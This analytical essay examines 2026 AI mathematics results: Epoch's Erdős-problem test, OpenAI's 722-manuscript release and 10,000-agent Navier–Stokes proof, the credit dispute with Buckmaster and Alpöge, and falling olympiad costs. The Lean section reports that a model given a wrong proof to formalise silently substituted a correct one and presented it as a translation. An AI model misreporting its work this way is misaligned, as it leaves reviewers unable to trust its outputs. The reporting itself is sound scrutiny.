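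In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Bloom picked 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each had to be a conjecture whose solution, if found by a person, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt per conjecture and has to prove or disprove it in Lean. It can run code, pass parts of the work to copies of itself, and search 476,000 stored mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it can't use the internet. The attempt ends when the model settles the conjecture, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours. A separate program checks that the Lean proof is valid and proves exactly the statement Epoch supplied.

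The statements also needed human work. Epoch took 50 of them from an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. It used AI to formalise the other problems, and Bloom checked that each statement matched the original. The 68 conjectures cover 65 numbered problems. Three of the conjectures concern the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour, with one conjecture for each possible answer. Proving any of the three would disprove the other two, so one such proof could add three to a model's score.

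Five AI models took the test in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none. Two successes are too few to rank the models. Astra's result alone is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, where the problems have short answers that people already knew. In Epoch's test, it had to solve open problems and write the full proofs in Lean. Epoch lists the Lean requirement as a limitation, since a model might find a correct proof but run out of money before formalising it. The 3% is therefore a low estimate of the share of these problems Astra could solve in ordinary language.

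The budget also puts a ceiling on the cost of a solved problem:

| What the cost includes | Maximum total | Maximum per solved conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's two successful attempts | $600 | $300 |
| All 68 of Astra's attempts | $20,400 | $10,200 |
| All 340 attempts by the five models | $102,000 | $51,000 |

The first row is roughly what it would cost to repeat a success, assuming someone already knew which conjecture the model could solve and the model succeeded again. The second is the cost of finding those two successes among the 68. The third adds the cost of finding out which model to use. The real totals could be lower, because some attempts may have reached the 72-hour limit before spending $300. None of the rows includes Bloom's time or the cost of building the test. They also leave out Epoch's further attempts with larger budgets or different software, which Epoch lists separately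 and doesn't count towards any model's score.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. Epoch credits many of the solutions to OpenAI's October release.

### 722 manuscripts from 4,000 problems

Readers can learn little about cost from a list of solutions, as OpenAI had already shown in August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra and estimated that the tokens needed to find all the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. People then used the Astra model to prepare the manuscripts, and it wrote a Lean proof of each result.

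Willison (2026) read the $2,000 as the price of each solution, though OpenAI's wording makes it the total, or $200 per solution. He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much it spent on problems it failed to solve, or how many there were. If the model had solved one problem in 34, as Astra did in Epoch's test, it would have had to try 340 problems to solve ten. With a $300 limit per problem, that could have cost up to $102,000. OpenAI's success rate may have been much better, but the $2,000 figure is compatible with either rate.

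The October release did include the number of problems tried. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, OpenAI claimed that a new internal model, in training since 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, which it didn't identify. On 6 October, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had published results from this model on GitHub. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 "families" of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation and published the results it judged significant enough.

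Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, by far the highest rate of the four efforts.

| Effort | Problems tried | Reported new results | Rate | How people checked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 700 | 4 or 5 | 0.6–0.7% | Expert evaluation and literature search |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | Not given in the news report |
| GPT-6 Astra, Epoch's test | 68 | 2 | 2.9% | Lean, with statements fixed in advance |
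| OpenAI's internal model | About 4,000 | 372 families | About 9% | Lean for some results |

The last row counts families, a different unit from the other rows. A family can contain several papers and may represent progress on a problem rather than a full solution. OpenAI also applied a significance filter, so the model may have solved some of the 4,000 problems without adding to the 372. The number of solved problems could therefore be higher or lower than 372. Reports such as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) treat the 372 families as 372 solved problems.

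The success rate is lower if only results with a formal proof count. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. If "main results" means the 372 families, that is about 156 families, or 4% of the problems tried. The other results may well be correct, but accepting them requires either an expert's reading or trust in the company's own checks.

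Epoch's list is a more independent test of the model, because Bloom chose the problems without regard to what OpenAI could solve. If all 17 solutions had come from OpenAI's release, the model would have solved 25% of an especially difficult set. The real share is lower, since other people and systems solved some of the problems first or alone, but "many" out of 17 would still put the model well ahead of Astra's two. The comparison isn't compute-matched, because Epoch allowed one attempt and $300, while OpenAI could use as many attempts as it liked. OpenAI also didn't need a Lean proof before counting a success.

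### Three hours per result

OpenAI said the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its service for harder questions. The wording does not make clear whether the average includes problems the model failed to solve.

If the time figure covers only the attempts that produced the published families, and failed attempts took just as long, the model spent 12,000 hours on 4,000 problems, or about 32 hours for each family of results. Failures may well take longer than successes, as they did in Nvidia's olympiad run.

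On the other reading, OpenAI divided the computation for all 4,000 problems by the number of results. Three hours for each of 372 families is 1,116 hours, or 17 minutes per problem. Three hours for each of the 722 manuscripts would give 32 minutes per problem. Either is a short time for a problem that specialists have failed to solve, though a model might stop early on most of them. The first reading fits the wording better and gives more plausible times, so the three-hour figure probably excludes failed attempts. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the total computation time.

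Three hours is a small amount of computation compared with the same model's work on Navier–Stokes. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that almost all of the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, says "most" rather than "almost all". If the claim is right, mathematicians didn't coach the model through these proofs.

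However, the claim doesn't rule out help inside the prompt, and a one-line hint made a large difference to both Gemini's results on the olympiad and AlphaEvolve's on Nikodym sets. The claim also doesn't establish how many times OpenAI ran each prompt.

### Corrections and outside readers

Errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, drawing on the news site Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations.

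Accounts differ on who found the flaws in the results. Infobae, citing Scientific American, says outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal audit found the issues. Fakti also quotes a company representative, through Retraction Watch, as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification.

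The 17 corrected or withdrawn manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure covers a single day and some of the changes concerned citations, so it isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. The withdrawals also show how one mistake can spread when a model builds new papers on its earlier ones.

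Readers disagreed about the quality of the writing. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one high-profile result and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". That reply is weak evidence, since language models often reject correct proofs.

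Poorly written manuscripts take longer to check. If an expert needed a week for each one, checking the half that haven't been fully verified would take one person about seven working years. In the Aletheia study, experts did this checking before Google DeepMind counted its successes. OpenAI has left much of it to readers, although it plans to pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the results. The three-hour average covers only the model's work.

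### The advisory group's rules

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) had told OpenAI a week earlier what to disclose. The group is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its nine members are mathematicians and physicists, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. Business Standard describes it as a panel that OpenAI formed, but AGMAI says that OpenAI approached some of the members about an advisory board and they set up an independent group instead. Members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

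AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release their results and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. The first is that companies should stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The more detailed rules are for companies that do it anyway. The table compares the main ones with what OpenAI released.

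| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Described only as an internal frontier model |
| Publish the prompts | Not published |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for some of the results |
| Give the time taken and the estimated cost of each result | Estimates of computation, with the three-hour average |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results, with more promised |
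| Report how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | A total of roughly 4,000 problems tried |
| Explain how the problems were chosen | No answer to Scientific American on whether the model posed some itself |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |

OpenAI said it had drawn on the recommendations, though it had only a week to act on them. It promised better citations and explanations in future releases and is looking at repositories run by the mathematical community. But the short notice doesn't explain why the model's name and the prompts are missing, since adding them would have taken little time. AGMAI hasn't endorsed the results. ETV Bharat reports that the group called the release the start of a process because people still need time to understand the work.

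Some mathematicians instead judged the release by AGMAI's opening request. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring that request and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association's members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so its opposition was predictable. Its point about access still matters for the evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI can give the model the same 4,000 problems and see how many it solves. Many mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October still criticised the secrecy, and Hindustan Times reports that they did not think AI companies were keeping their promises to be more transparent.

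OpenAI disclosed more than most developers do by giving the total of 4,000. But AGMAI asked for failures "of comparable difficulty", and the total doesn't show how hard the unsolved problems were. If the 4,000 included 500 fairly easy questions and the model solved 350 of those, it would have solved only 22 of the 3,500 harder ones, a rate close to Aletheia's. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well, which would let other researchers judge their difficulty and try them with their own models.

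How OpenAI chose the problems could matter even more. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because those questions were so specific, or ran so far against what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If so, the 9% partly reflects the model's choice of questions, and a model that tends to pose questions it can answer would score higher than one working through Bloom's list.

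## What went into OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single problem for the proof it announced on 8 September. It began the effort after hearing rumours that other people had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Most of the October manuscripts, by contrast, came from one agent responding to one prompt.

### A flow that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed and has a viscosity of 1, they are

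∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − Δu + ∇p = f and ∇ · u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The term Δu represents viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense. But nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether it can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. A real fluid consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so at a singularity the equations stop describing it.

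The official problem offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. According to statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats periodically. According to C and D, a smooth force can make a flow break down in those two settings. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

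In OpenAI's solution, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion, and at time t = 1 the speed becomes infinite at a single point, although the total energy stays finite. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, show that shortly before then the highest speed is at least a constant times

(1 − t)^(−(1 + δ)/2)

where δ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 100, this bound rises slightly more than tenfold.

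The construction begins with a vortex that spins faster as it shrinks and becomes longer relative to its width. This vortex alone would need an outside force that becomes infinite, which the problem doesn't allow. The proof therefore adds short bursts of rapid oscillation, called pulses. A pulse's velocity averages out to roughly zero, but the momentum it transports depends on products of velocities and doesn't average out. Neighbouring layers of fluid in the vortex move at different speeds, which amplifies each pulse before viscosity damps it. With the right directions and strengths, the pulses supply the momentum that the vortex was missing. They also introduce smaller errors, which the proof corrects repeatedly until the remaining force is smooth.

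### Expert opinion and the prize

OpenAI released a 166-page paper and Lean code that runs to 616,000 lines, according to Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who co-led the 67-problem AlphaEvolve study, confirmed that the code compiled. He said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "the community seems to have the consensus that it is correct".

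Specialists have also started to study how far the result extends. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol prove that flows sharing key properties with OpenAI's stay regular if the force is analytic in space, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Analytic functions are much more rigid than merely smooth ones, so this kind of singularity seems to depend on the extra freedom of smooth forces.

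The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't awarded the prize. Gamburd reports that within a week of the announcement, the institute was contemplating the news that the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* don't allow anyone to submit a solution directly. The solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, and at least two years must then pass. According to MathWorld's summary of the rules, mathematicians worldwide must also generally accept it. The institute therefore can't consider this proof before September 2028. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

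### From 100 agents to 10,000

On 1 September, OpenAI set its new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems, a few other famous problems and some easier ones. It divided the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity even without an outside force. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the large problems, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. On 5 September a group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then formalised and verified the proof in Lean.

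| Work | Agents | Time | Messages | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler proof | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 in the successful group | About 88 hours after the first launch | 2.7 million | About 130 billion |
| Lean formalisation | Not disclosed | 17 more hours | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| All problems attempted | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 4.9 million | About 300 billion |

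Of the 300 billion tokens in total, 130 billion went to Navier–Stokes and the rest to other problems. OpenAI doesn't say whether it counted the Euler run as part of the Navier–Stokes work. The 130 billion tokens alone are about 56 times what Nvidia's system used for its entire 2026 olympiad exam.

If 10,000 agents had worked for all 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of work by a single agent. The true total is probably lower, because OpenAI moved many agents to the problem partway through. The Euler run took about 50 hours and can't have started before the first agents did, so the agents working on Navier–Stokes had the Euler proof for at most about 38 of the 88 hours.

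### What people decided

OpenAI's announcement attributes the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper itself acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. OpenAI's account shows that people made several decisions during the run but leaves out most details.

| Decision | What OpenAI has described | What its announcement leaves out |
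|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Rumours and the model's strong test results prompted an attempt on all open Millennium problems | What exactly the rumours were |
| Versions of the problem | Separate groups worked on A and B, which would show smoothness, and on C and D, which would show breakdown | The prompts and the number of agents on each version |
| Order of work | The Euler result led OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes | The other easier problems and how the agents did on them |
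| Transfer of ideas | OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts | How often this happened, what was in the prompts, and whether people chose the insights |
| Choice of model | OpenAI switched to a further-trained version during the run | When it switched and what the extra training covered |

The transfer of ideas matters most for judging how independently the agents worked. OpenAI confirms that the successful group received this guidance, and says the new prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If so, people didn't need to supply any of the mathematics. But a person or Codex still had to recognise which partial results from thousands of agents were worth sharing, and good choices could save a lot of work in a search this large.

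OpenAI hasn't reported a run of the same size that left out either the transfers or the Euler proof, so nobody can measure what each contributed. The Euler proof may have given the agents a method they could adapt, or it may mainly have shown OpenAI where to direct its computing power.

Rumours that somebody had solved a famous problem could also have helped, by hinting that a solution was possible. AlphaEvolve did much better on Nikodym sets after mathematicians gave it a similar hint by telling it what size was possible. It is unclear whether OpenAI told its agents, but the rumours did lead the company to spend heavily on problems that had defeated experts for decades.

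### An illustrative price

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the run cost. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that he estimated the computation cost several million dollars. NPR estimated roughly $6 million to $10 million for Navier–Stokes and $15 million to $20 million for all the problems, based on the public price of OpenAI's most advanced available model.

NPR's figures only illustrate the scale. OpenAI doesn't sell the model it used, and a retail price differs from the cost of running a model on one's own chips. The published token counts cover only what the agents wrote. Agents that read each other's messages also process a lot of input, which customers normally pay for too. The estimates don't appear to include the cost of training the model or paying the people who directed the run.

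### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumours turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who later announced the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They also believed they had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but hadn't verified it. Neither result solved a Millennium problem. They had worked on this for about a year with several companies' models, including OpenAI's.

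According to Quanta Magazine, both teams built on the ideas of Diego Córdoba, of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method builds a singularity by layering an infinite sequence of smooth flows. By 2023 they had used it to make a version of the Euler equations break down, but combining the layers produced a force that wasn't smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge removed that obstacle for the Euler equations. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

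Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend more time making their proofs readable. When they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress, they rushed out their results just before midnight on 7 September, twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI acknowledges that they were first on the forced Euler problem and claims the Navier–Stokes result as its own.

The more serious disagreement is about whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's unpublished work. Buckmaster said at first that he wasn't accusing anyone and didn't know whether the company had used their data. Two weeks later he told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" had known more than they admitted, adding that "they" could mean the agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes this as a question of trust, because researchers need to know whether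 they can safely use a company's tools for unpublished discoveries.

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its public release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it wrote that, "while unlikely", it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

The dates support part of OpenAI's reply. Its agents found the proof two days before Buckmaster and Alpöge published, so the agents can't have read the published papers. They could have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work, which was available to any mathematician.

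The proofs also differ. Lei and Ren explain that Buckmaster and Alpöge's constructions amplify finer and finer layers, each using the flow built so far. OpenAI's construction uses pulses to supply the momentum missing from a single collapsing vortex. OpenAI's Euler result also needs no outside force, unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge's. These differences make it unlikely that OpenAI's system simply copied their argument, but they don't rule out a more general influence. Knowing that experts were making progress with smooth forces could help a company decide what its agents should work on, even if it never saw any of their proof.

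The two sides also disagree about what happened after they made contact. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for its rival. OpenAI writes that it offered the pair a joint announcement, a look at all its prompts and, later, the proof. An outside investigator with access to the prompts, the agents' logs and the training data could resolve much of the dispute about data. Resolving the rest would require a record of the conversations.

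### What the Lean check covers

The Lean code doesn't help resolve the dispute over credit, because it would compile whether the agents invented every idea, found some in published papers or picked some up from training data.

The Lean proof also provides little evidence about whether the argument in the 166-page paper is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains why. When a company asks an AI system to turn a written proof into Lean, it usually counts the job as done once Lean accepts a proof of the right theorem, so the system is free to repair mistakes or use a different argument.

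Bastounis and colleagues tested this with the simple claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative when x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. Astra's supposed translation into Lean was a valid proof, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the wrong ones it was given.

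They found less dramatic mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean version needs m + 5, so the Lean code doesn't confirm the paper's stronger estimate. In the part that rules out a second solution with the same force, the paper and the code prove different bounds on the effect of pressure, by different methods.

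Neither example shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether it is. The extra derivative may well be harmless, since the functions involved have derivatives of every order. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. That is plausible, but if so, people still have to check the written proof separately.

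### A proof that few people could read

Many mathematicians wanted a solution to Navier–Stokes because they expected it to explain something about fluids, but in September they were disappointed. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how its ideas fit together. He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting, but said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much".

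Maynard was also one of 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement on 11 September criticising the AI companies' goals. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the statement was titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" and that its signatories warned the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers had similar problems, and Buckmaster described their Euler paper as "AI slop". But the pair had spent weeks trying to understand what the models had given them, and Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. A reader of OpenAI's paper had nobody comparable to ask for an explanation.

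Lei and Ren, both at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since done much of the rewriting. Their first paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), explains how to build the collapsing vortex and introduces a simpler model of its core. Part II, which followed in November, explains the pulses and the corrections. They also streamlined some steps. For example, they recalculate the pressure once per round of corrections, while OpenAI's paper does so several times. They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original mathematical contribution.

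The two papers are further evidence that the written construction works, because they go through it in detail and spell out the calculations. They also make the September complaints partly out of date, at least for specialists. Together they run to more than 280 pages, over 100 more than OpenAI's original, and Part II appeared about two months after the agents had finished.

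## How far the inputs should discount the results

OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. People who accept the proof can disagree about how much this much computation should lower their opinion of the model. Some think heavy computation and human preparation make comparisons with people unfair. Others think that only the result counts, or that the cost matters little because it will soon fall.

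### Three views of an expensive result

After the 2025 olympiad, Emily Riehl argued in Scientific American that best-of-n made a head-to-head comparison with students not entirely fair. Tao had the same concern when he warned about contest formats. Riehl also doubted that even a fairly won medal would reveal much about research, where a problem can take nine years instead of nine hours. She quoted Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, who had arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and found himself "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

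Davis and Marcus were less sure how large the discount should be. They called the golds "awfully impressive", but wanted to know how much computation each problem took and how much expert work went into training. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in economic terms in *The Price of Progress*, arguing that a model that gains many points only by using far more computation is a smaller practical advance than its score suggests.

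Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that the gold "may end up looking like a moon-landing moment for AI". Davis and Marcus thought this was a preposterous way to describe a 45-way tie for 27th place in a school contest. But the comparison contains a real argument, because a moon landing shows that people can reach the moon, however much it costs.

People who run tests have a more practical reason to give models plenty of resources. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by the team behind MathArena, describes a test on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. The team at first let each model run code at most 20 times per problem. Increasing the limit to 200 raised DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 25% to 50%. The old limit was fair because it was the same for every model, but it hid much of what DeepSeek-v3.2 could do.

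Cline, a company that sells a coding agent, makes the most direct forecast of falling costs. Its *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) predicts that models running on phones will solve the 2027 olympiad problems. Epoch AI made a more cautious version of the argument after the 2025 contest. Public models had solved each of five problems at a certain level of difficulty at least once, but not reliably. The gold-medal systems solved all three IMO problems of that difficulty in their only submission, so Epoch thought the new techniques could make models more reliable at that level. That evidence was weak, because one submission can come from many parallel runs.

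Riehl asked how a model compares with a student, while Bubeck cared about what AI can do at all, so both can be right. The forecast is different because later results can contradict it.

### From 32 attempts to one

The starting point in 2025 was low. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded full proofs by several leading models within hours of the release of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Only Gemini 2.5 Pro got a meaningful score, about 25%. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%, so Gemini must have come out afterwards. On the 2025 IMO, Gemini reached 31.6% by choosing among 32 attempts, and it needed Huang and Yang's loop to solve five problems.

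MathArena repeated the exercise with the 2026 USAMO. Each model took the exam four times, and MathArena averaged the scores instead of picking the best proofs. A jury of three models graded the solutions. People then reviewed them all, but mostly relied on the jury to find flaws in solutions to the two geometry problems. GPT-5.4 averaged 95.2%, or 40 out of 42 points, while the best human contestant scored 35.

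A model may do well on an old contest because it has seen the solutions in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 74.4%, is least open to this doubt because Google released it in February, before the contest. GPT-5.4 came out in the same month as the contest, which left little time to train on the solutions. GPT-5.5 scored even higher, at 98.2%, but it came out in April, a month after the contest, so it may have seen them. Among models released before the contest, the single-attempt score therefore rose from under 5% to at least 74% in a year.

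An easier exam probably doesn't explain the rise. SU-01, the small open model that Li and colleagues trained, scored 21 points on the 2025 IMO and only 15 on the 2026 USAMO when it wrote one solution per problem.

In July 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on that year's IMO. The model had no tools or harness and wrote four independent solutions to each problem. A panel of three models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, specified in advance by Anthropic, and gave each 7 points. Anthropic released the model after the contest, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, two months before the problems were made public.

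| Contest | Model | Proofs per problem | Score | Could it have seen the solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | Best model released before the contest | One | Just under 5% | No |
| USAMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One | About 25% | Unlikely |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of 32 | 31.6% | No |
| USAMO 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | One | 74.4% | No |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | One | 95.2% | Very unlikely |
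| IMO 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | One | 100% | Unlikely, given its cutoff |

Where the table gives one proof per problem, the score is an average over repeated runs or, for Opus 5, the human grade of one solution fixed in advance.

Anthropic's result should be read with some caution because the company tested its own model. Its panel of three judges included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which MathArena had found too generous. Gemini gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1% of the points, while human reviewers gave them 47.0%. Anthropic reduced the risk of generous grading by requiring all three judges to agree, but humans checked only six of the 24 solutions. Solving a problem in four out of four attempts also doesn't prove near-perfect reliability, since a model that succeeds half the time would do so in about one of every 16 sets of four attempts.

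Even so, Anthropic's test used far less computation than Nvidia's. Anthropic capped each answer at 256,000 tokens, so a complete exam took at most about 1.5 million, apart from one answer that ran out of space and had to start again. Nvidia's system used 2.31 billion tokens on the same six problems, roughly 1,500 times that maximum, and scored 30 points. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists a speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Opus 5. At that speed, one copy of the model could write three maximum-length answers in about four hours, within a single exam session. However, the same article lists a maximum answer length of 128,000 tokens for the public model, half of what Anthropic allowed in its test.

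These results support Epoch's forecast for olympiad problems. What took a scaffold and dozens of attempts in 2025 took one attempt in 2026.

### Where scaffolds still help

Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFyn Technical Report*, tested several models on the 2026 IMO, running each in its provider's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, a harness that works in rounds. Each round starts with a fresh session and notes from the earlier ones, and AutoFyn tries to refute proofs by searching small cases for counterexamples. Every model that had room to improve scored higher with AutoFyn. Hasan and colleagues built the harness, so they had a reason to want this result, but it fits what happened to SU-01 in Huang and Yang's loop. A scaffold can still add points on olympiad problems if the model doesn't already get full marks without it.

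Fewer models reach the maximum score on harder tasks. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a workflow that spreads a problem over several sessions in which models solve, review and verify. The workflow raised GPT-5.6's score on Lean-Eval, a test from the Lean community, from 112 to 251 out of 304. Several sessions use more computation than one, which may account for some of the gain. Outside mathematics, the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra on the same day at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

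Scaffolds have therefore become less important for a fixed set of problems but remain important at the frontier. A reader who discounts every 2026 result as heavily as the 2025 golds will underrate today's models on olympiads. A record on a new and harder test may still have depended on a scaffold, even though olympiad problems no longer require one.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in prices. They combined Epoch AI's records of the tokens that models used on benchmarks with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For the models that offered the best score at a given price, they fitted

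log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

with scores on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c shows how the price changes over time if the score stays the same. It corresponds to a fall of roughly 5 to 10 times a year.

For a mock version of the AIME, the estimate was a factor of 11.7 a year, with a 90% interval from 5.3 to 25.9. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

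Both can be true because one figure tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance and the other tracks the cost of the record. If a model that gets half of a test right costs $100 to run this year, some model should do the same next year for $10 to $20. But the new record-holder might get 80% right by reasoning for much longer, and running it could cost $300 to $1,800. In an extreme case that Gundlach and colleagues give, computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the record costs ten times as much.

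A result that is expensive now can therefore become cheap later, even while headline results keep getting more expensive. Prices fell fastest for high scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the best-scoring group of models and 1.7 a year for the weakest.

Olympiad costs seem to have fallen at least as fast. In 2025 MathArena paid about $54 for GPT-5 to attempt each IMO problem 32 times, and the model earned 38.1% of the points. Cline reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on the 2026 exam for $3.23. This price covers only the best attempt at each problem, and Cline doesn't give the cost of the others. Ten attempts per problem at that price would still total only about $32.

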